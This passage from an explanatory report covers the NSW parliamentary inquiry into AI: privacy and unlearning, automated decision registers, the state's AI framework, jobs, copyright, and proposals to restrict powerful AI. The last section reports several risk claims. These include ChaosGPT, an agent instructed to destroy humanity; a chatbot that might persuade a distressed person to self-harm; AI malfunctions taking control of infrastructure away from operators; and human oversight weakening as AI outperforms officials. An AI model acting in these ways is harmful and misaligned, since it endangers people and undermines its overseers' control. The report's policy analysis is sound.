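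Removing unlawful data from a model without deleting the whole model is difficult, even when the data were only a small part of what went into it. Paul Tyler, a privacy researcher at CSIRO, explained in oral evidence that a large model stores what it has learned as a complex set of numbers, so nobody can simply find one person's details and take them out. He said that models that seemed to no longer contain a piece of information had produced it again when someone questioned them cleverly enough. There was no technical solution at that point, he said, according to NSW Parliament's transcript.

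His evidence supports disgorgement where an agency has trained its own model. The remedy would be harder to use if the agency had bought the model from a company that sells it to many other customers, because the PPIP Act governs state agencies and deleting the agency's copy would leave the company's original untouched.

Salinger designed several of its proposals to match expected changes in federal privacy law, but only some of those changes have been made. Federal amendments passed in late 2024 require organisations to describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies from 10 December 2026, but they did not include a fair and reasonable test. The new duty does not apply to NSW agencies because they are outside this federal law.

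The Information and Privacy Commission (IPC) oversees the PPIP Act and the GIPA Act. It was much more satisfied with existing policy than Salinger or the Ombudsman were, and called the AI Assurance Framework robust. This could only be a judgement about the framework's design, because there were no public figures on how agencies used it. The Ombudsman noted that the IPC had itself raised concerns about the limited visibility of ADM in government.

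The IPC mainly asked for the GIPA Act, the state's freedom of information law, to require agencies to disclose their use of AI. The Act lets anyone ask an agency for documents, but people are unlikely to ask about a system they have never heard of. It also requires agencies to publish some information without a request, including their policies and a register of larger contracts. Adding AI use to that list would extend an existing duty, with a regulator already in place to enforce it.

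Secrecy also matters to the Independent Commission Against Corruption (ICAC), which investigates corruption in the state's public sector. Its submission described AI as a possible means of corruption. For example, a dishonest official who could alter a model or its data might favour a friend's application while the result still looked impartial. In oral evidence, ICAC described AI as a tool for fighting corruption too. An agency that uses AI to look for suspicious payments must also control who can change what the system looks for.

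### What happened after the inquiry

The committee recommended a public register of automated decision-making systems, which it added to its draft report in a late amendment. The register went further than the Ombudsman's one-off map because agencies would have to keep it up to date. The committee also called for a Chief AI Officer. Its minutes record a separate proposal for an AI Commissioner, similar in title to the independent AI Safety Commissioner that the public works engineers had wanted.

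The government replied in October 2024 that it would consider whether it needed a central office for AI policy and would try to make the use of automated decision-making (ADM) more visible in high-risk cases. It did not agree to a public register of all ADM systems. According to InnovationAus, its reasons were that ADM is too widespread and has no universally accepted definition.

The objection about definitions has some merit, because a legal duty to register systems needs clearer limits than a voluntary survey. Without them, agencies would not know whether to list every spreadsheet formula. But parliament could write its own definition without waiting for universal agreement, and could limit the register to decisions that significantly affect people. The argument that ADM is everywhere is weaker, because widespread use is also a good reason for the public to want a list.

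The government set up a central Office for AI in 2025, for an initial two years, to work alongside the AI Review Committee, according to techpartner.news' *NSW govt creates Office for Artificial Intelligence*. The office is part of Digital NSW, which already ran the government's AI framework. Inside State Government reported that Laura Christie spoke for the office at its launch as Government Chief Information and Digital Officer. That role is broader than the Chief AI Officer the inquiry committee had in mind.

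The government also made the AI Review Committee more independent. In September 2025, Edward Santow, a former federal Human Rights Commissioner and co-director of the Human Technology Institute, became its chair. The government also appointed seven other new members. An outside chair makes it harder for agencies to let projects through without proper scrutiny, but the committee still reviews only the projects referred to it.

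The government has changed the framework twice. In 2024 it renamed it the AI Assessment Framework and built it into the state's general checks on digital projects. OpenGov Asia reported that the new version kept the A$5 million and Digital Restart Fund thresholds for those checks and left agencies to assess their other AI systems themselves. In October 2025 the government added guidance on AI agents, which can carry out a series of actions with little supervision. Agents make the Ombudsman's legal question harder, because an official may approve the overall task without considering each decision the agent makes.

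The second revision came in January 2026, according to Issa's *AI, But Make It Responsible* (2026). In its announcement, *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework*, the NSW Government described the old self-assessments as "lengthy" and "subjective". The new process automatically determines how much oversight and expert review a system needs, and takes less than 30 minutes instead of days. iTnews noted in *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"* that the new process could also speed up approval for low-risk systems.

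The government's description of the old process supports the Ombudsman's doubts more than the IPC's praise. One of the main weaknesses of the 2022 version was how much room agencies had to decide for themselves that a project needed no outside review. They now have less room to do so, but the result still depends on the information they enter. A low risk rating also does not give an agency legal authority to automate a decision that parliament gave to an official.

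## Jobs, copyright and severe harm from AI

Submitters also asked New South Wales to act on jobs, copyright and the most capable AI models, although the state has limited powers in these areas.

### What the forecasts assumed

Supporters of rapid adoption could point to large economic forecasts. The Tech Council and Microsoft estimated in 2023 that generative AI could add between A$45 billion and A$115 billion a year to Australia's economy by 2030. Microsoft sells generative AI, so it had an interest in a high estimate. CSIRO (2023), the national science agency, cited the estimate and gave its breakdown: 70 per cent of the gain would come from higher labour productivity, 20 per cent from better output, and 10 per cent from new products and services. The range runs from low to high adoption, so the gain depends heavily on how quickly businesses take up the technology.

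The NSW Productivity Commission estimated that new technology could raise gross state product, the value of everything the state produces in a year, by 11.8 per cent by 2034–35. In oral evidence on 8 March 2024, Peter Achterstraat, the commissioner, said that fully adopting the technologies could improve gross state product by up to 3 per cent over about ten years. In a letter 17 days later, Achterstraat and Costa (2024) corrected this to growth of 3 per cent a year, sustained for more than ten years.

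Growth at that rate would make the economy about 34 per cent larger after a decade, but much of that growth would happen without the new technology. A gain of 11.8 per cent over twelve years adds about 0.9 percentage points to growth each year, so the two figures are compatible if the economy would otherwise grow by about 2 per cent a year.

Neither target date has arrived, so nobody can yet check the forecasts. CSIRO cited experiments that measured whether AI makes individual workers more productive. In a study of 5,179 customer support workers, those using generative AI resolved 14 per cent more queries an hour. Management consultants using GPT-4 worked 25 per cent faster on tasks that suited the model, and their work was 40 per cent better. On tasks chosen to be beyond GPT-4, they were 19 per cent less likely to reach a correct answer.

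CSIRO concluded that productivity gains were possible but "not assured", because companies also have to reorganise work around the tools. The AI models of late 2026 are far more capable than the ones in these experiments, which makes large gains on individual tasks more plausible than they were in 2023. Those gains are still not enough to forecast the effect on a whole economy, since a company gains little from writing reports faster if nobody needs more reports.

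### Tasks, jobs and who gains

CSIRO expected AI to change or replace tasks more often than entire jobs. If a machine scans the goods in a shop, for instance, the shop assistant still restocks shelves and helps customers. CSIRO's main example of a failed prediction was a 2013 Oxford study that put 47 per cent of US jobs at risk of automation. CSIRO wrote that this "simply did not occur". That was slightly unfair, because the Oxford researchers had estimated which jobs computers might be able to do over an unspecified period, not how many would disappear by a given year. CSIRO also conceded that generative AI could make the next decade different from the last.

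Distinguishing tasks from jobs is useful, but it isn't enough to predict whether people will lose work. Suppose ten people each spend a fifth of their time on a task that AI takes over. Four fifths of each job remains, but the employer now needs only eight people to do the same amount of work. Whether it keeps all ten depends on whether lower costs bring in more customers and whether the staff can do something else.

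The SDA, the shop workers' union, has more than 65,000 members in NSW shops, fast food outlets and warehouses. In its *Submission to the Inquiry into artificial intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023), the union warned that self-serve checkouts and automated warehouses could lead to redundancies, less secure work and lower wages. It wanted employers to pay into a training fund for each worker, much as they pay into superannuation, Australia's compulsory retirement savings. It also wanted employers to retrain or redeploy people whose jobs disappear, and to pay proper redundancy if they can't.

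The union was just as concerned about workers who keep their jobs but are managed by software. *Supplementary submission to inquiry into AI in New South Wales* (2024), a paper on labour law written for the committee after the hearings, calls this "algorithmic management", which includes using AI to monitor staff and to help decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss. The SDA said that automated rosters sometimes failed to account for workers' family commitments and that automated systems could set unrealistic workloads. It asked for safety rules on allocating work automatically, a ban on using AI to monitor lawful union activity, and a right for unions to inspect the software.

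The state could act on these requests because workplace safety is largely a matter of state law. The NSW government used that power in its Digital Work Systems Bill. The SDA praised the bill in *Shop and warehouse workers welcome new digital safety laws* for letting the safety regulator and unions inspect unsafe digital work systems. This is close to what the union had asked for in 2023, though a union may need to see how a system works before it can tell whether it is unsafe.

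The Campaign for AI Safety accepted that AI could raise output but doubted that most people would share the gain. Workers who use AI well and are hard to replace can command higher pay because employers compete for them, while people whose tasks AI can do have less bargaining power. The campaign thought few workers in the state would be in the first group, and that much of the profit would go to the companies that own the technology, such as Microsoft, Google and Meta. It argued that the state might have to change its tax and welfare policies if many people lost work permanently. But income tax and most welfare payments are federal, so NSW could do little of this alone.

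The campaign's argument about bargaining power was stronger than its figures. It noted that real wage growth in Australia had slowed to 0.5 per cent a year in the five years to November 2018, from 1.8 per cent in the previous five, but admitted that the causes were not well understood. The slowdown also came before generative AI. The campaign cited a World Economic Forum survey in which employers expected a net loss of 14 million jobs worldwide, but their forecast covered the effects of many changes besides AI.

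*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, later provided better evidence. It used US payroll records to study occupations highly exposed to AI, and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in those occupations had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. Brynjolfsson had also worked on the customer support study, in which AI helped inexperienced staff the most. Both findings can be right, because a tool that makes each junior worker more productive can also let a company hire fewer of them. The payroll study covers only the United States and does not prove that AI caused the whole decline. But it is a good reason not to rely heavily on the idea that AI changes tasks without reducing employment.

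### Skills and schools

Submitters who disagreed about job losses could still agree on training. In its *Submission to the inquiry into artificial intelligence in New South Wales* (2023), the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE) asked the state to teach existing educators how to use AI and to give them paid leave to learn. Without leave, teachers would have to fit the training around a full timetable. ATSE also wanted ethics training for public servants who use AI to support decisions, and regular reporting on those decisions.

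The academy cited a 2020 survey in which 69 per cent of Australians thought AI would do more good than harm. The Campaign for AI Safety commissioned a 2023 survey in which 57 per cent thought AI created more problems than it solved. Opinion may have changed after ChatGPT appeared, but the questions also differed, so the two results are poor evidence of a trend.

The Copyright Advisory Group represents almost 9,550 schools and most of Australia's public vocational colleges on copyright matters. Its *CAG Submission to the Portfolio Committee's (Premier and Finance) Inquiry* (2024) said it was unclear whether or how the law let schools use AI tools for teaching. The question became more pressing in October 2025, when NSW began giving public school students from Year 5 access to its own chatbot, NSWEduChat.

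### Copyright and AI training

Creators' bodies were more concerned about how companies had built the tools. The Australian Writers' Guild, the Australian Society of Authors and APRA AMCOS (2023), which represents more than 115,000 songwriters, composers and music publishers, wanted developers to obtain consent, pay for the work they use and disclose their training data. Consent and payment depend on disclosure, because an author who can't find out whether a company copied her book has no practical way to refuse permission or ask for payment.

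The Australian Copyright Council (2023) argued that training AI models on protected works without permission might already be illegal. Anyone who reproduces a substantial part of a protected work needs the owner's permission unless an exception applies. Training a model may involve copying works on a huge scale, and the Council thought no Australian exception was likely to cover this. It considered the existing law balanced and saw no case for a new exception. It also reminded the state that the Constitution limits its power to write its own exceptions.

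Relying on existing law has a geographical weakness, because Australian copyright law covers copying done in Australia and companies train most large AI models elsewhere. The Council pointed to lawsuits in the United States, including one by authors against Meta. In June 2025 the judge in that case ruled for Meta under the American doctrine of fair use, although he said that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. An Australian author with a strong claim under Australian law may therefore still have to argue it under another country's law.

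The Copyright Advisory Group accepted that developers might need licences if training AI could harm the interests of copyright owners, but it wanted a new public interest exception for material that AI produces in class. It complained that Australian schools already pay, under a compulsory licensing scheme, to use material that anyone can read free on the internet. It feared that without an exception, schools would also have to pay when they put such material through an AI tool.

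The group attached ten examples of uses that it considered harmless, including a worked example of multiplication, a free factsheet on bullying rewritten in easier English, and a maths worksheet for Year 2. Most are hard to object to. The worksheet is less clear, because educational publishers sell worksheets, and a school that can generate them in seconds may stop buying them. An exception that depends on whether a use harms the market would have to deal with that case.

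The group also said that Australia was out of step with six jurisdictions whose laws allow, or probably allow, text and data mining. This means using computers to analyse large amounts of material, and can include training AI. The group's own notes show that these laws vary widely. Japan allows commercial mining, but the United Kingdom's exception covers only non-commercial research, and the European Union lets copyright owners opt out of commercial mining. Australia could follow the United Kingdom or the European Union and still leave creators with considerable control.

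A New Approach, an arts and culture think tank, told the committee that artists had mixed views on AI. Artists who are enthusiastic about AI tools do not necessarily consent to companies training AI on their work. A composer, for example, might use AI to finish a demo but object to a company training on her recordings.

The committee sided with the creators' bodies. In Recommendation 3 of its report, it asked the NSW Government to press the federal government for greater protection of creative workers' copyright and intellectual property. The state accepted the recommendation, and the Australian Writers' Guild praised the decision in *AWG welcomes NSW Government response to AI recommendations*. The Guild was still quoting the commitment in March 2026, in its *AWG and AWGACS Submission to NSW Legislative Council inquiry into data centres*. Accepting the recommendation left the state in an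 awkward position, because the NSW Department of Education also hosts the small secretariat that helps the Copyright Advisory Group argue for wider exceptions.

The federal government received conflicting advice. A Senate committee found in late 2024 that AI developers should license and pay for copyrighted data, according to iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*. In 2025 the federal Productivity Commission, which is separate from the state one, asked whether Australia should adopt an exception for text and data mining. The Australian Society of Authors (2025) responded with evidence that authors and the public opposed it. In the Australian Writers' Guild's *Australian creative workers reject Productivity Commission proposal on artificial intelligence* (2025), creators objected that an exception would retrospectively legalise the theft of their work. That would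 depend on the drafting, since an exception could be limited to future copying.

In October 2025 the federal Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, ruled out the exception and asked an expert group to consider licensing instead. That was a clear win for the creators' bodies, but it did not by itself get creators paid. The dispute over schools also continued. In Copyright Agency's *Education giants seek midnight raid on creator rights* (2026), creators' groups accused education departments and private schools of seeking exceptions well beyond the amendments already agreed. In July 2026 Smartcopying's *Using Generative AI Platforms in TAFEs* (2026), official guidance for vocational colleges, still told staff that Australian courts had yet to consider several questions about AI and copyright.

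### Limits on powerful AI

The Campaign for AI Safety wanted to stop AI from becoming more powerful. It warned that people could misuse advanced systems for cyberattacks, mass deception or biological weapons, and that a malfunction could make operators lose control of dams, electricity or air traffic. It said developers did not understand how their models worked internally. Once a dangerous model existed, people could copy it, so the campaign thought it safer to stop anyone from building one.

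The campaign asked NSW to ban the development of any general-purpose model more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The state would monitor electricity use in data centres, make cloud companies check their customers' identities, and impose heavy fines and criminal penalties. The campaign admitted that the ban would have little effect in NSW, because companies develop almost all such models overseas. It would mainly have been a signal to other governments.

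A stricter limit would have applied to public bodies and critical infrastructure, which could not have used models that took more than 10²³ calculations to train. The campaign gave this as roughly the figure for GPT-3, released in 2020. The number of calculations is usually estimated as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training. For GPT-3, this is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³, so the limit would have ruled it out. The campaign nevertheless said the limit would allow OpenAI's most-used services, and it attached draft guidelines for public servants using ChatGPT.

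The campaign's requests about testing and disclosure were more practical. It asked NSW to buy AI only from developers that kept testing their models for safety, published the results of independent evaluations, disclosed the sources of their training data and spent heavily on safety research. A state can set these conditions in its own contracts. The campaign also wanted companies to give similar information to other customers in NSW, and used a California bill by Senator Scott Wiener as a model. A later Wiener bill became law in September 2025 and requires large developers of advanced AI to publish their safety plans. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a thousand times the campaign's limit.

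The campaign proposed redirecting state spending on the AI industry to safety research, arguing that businesses were already adopting AI enthusiastically. CSIRO, however, described adoption in Australia as still emerging and said that small businesses were finding AI harder to afford.

Good Ancestors Policy (2023) argued that the state's AI Assurance Framework focused too much on how an agency would use a system and too little on what the system could do. A customer service chatbot has a harmless purpose, for example, but might still persuade a distressed person to harm themselves. The group wanted developers to accept joint liability for such harm, because an agency that buys a model has little ability to find or fix its faults.

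Good Ancestors Policy also doubted that human oversight of AI would last, and expected officials to face the same problem as chess players. A skilled player can usefully check the suggestions of a weak chess program, but as the program improves, the player understands fewer of its moves, and overruling it makes the result worse. The analogy suits tasks with a clear measure of success, which many government decisions lack.

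The group also addressed a harm that was already occurring. It asked the state to ban tools that make fake nude images of real people, which it considered to have no legitimate use. The eSafety Commissioner, the federal regulator for online safety, also wrote to the committee about online harm. In September 2025 the federal government said it would restrict access to these image tools.

Several private individuals also wrote about risks from AI. In oral evidence on 8 March 2024, a CSIRO witness said that fears of human extinction from AI were unfounded. According to Good Ancestors Policy, CSIRO had previously acknowledged that AI might be an existential threat and that this called for due diligence, but had played down the concern because the threat was not imminent.

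Good Ancestors Policy cited a 2022 survey of AI researchers in which 48 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Only about 17 per cent of the people invited replied, and they were guessing about something that has never happened. The survey still shows that the concern was common among people who knew the technology, so it is too strong to call the concern unfounded.

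Evidence on misuse is mixed. The group relied on an exercise in which students without scientific training used chatbots to gather information about dangerous pathogens. In January 2024 the research organisation RAND reported that, in its test, AI made no significant difference to the quality of biological attack plans. But in May 2025 Anthropic put stronger safeguards on a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would give people with basic technical training significant help with biological weapons. Anthropic's chief executive had predicted in 2023 that this danger might arrive within two or three years.

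Events up to late 2026 have not settled the argument about extinction, but the safety groups were right that the technology would move quickly. Good Ancestors Policy had described ChaosGPT, an experiment in which someone told an AI agent to destroy humanity, and argued that it failed only because the agent was not capable enough. Agents are now much more capable, so lack of capability is less of a safeguard. The proposed freeze would also have kept the state's agencies from using several generations of better tools.

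The proposal that made the most progress was for a national laboratory to test AI systems. In 2023, Good Ancestors Policy asked NSW to help create one, and it then took the proposal to the Senate. Its *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI* describes an institute that would evaluate advanced systems, support safety research and work with similar bodies abroad. The federal government announced an Australian AI Safety Institute in November 2025, with A$29.9 million and a planned start in early 2026. The institute's role is to test AI systems and advise government, and it has no power to license developers or block a model. The Australian Government (2026) later compared AI to electricity in its formal reply to the Senate committee.
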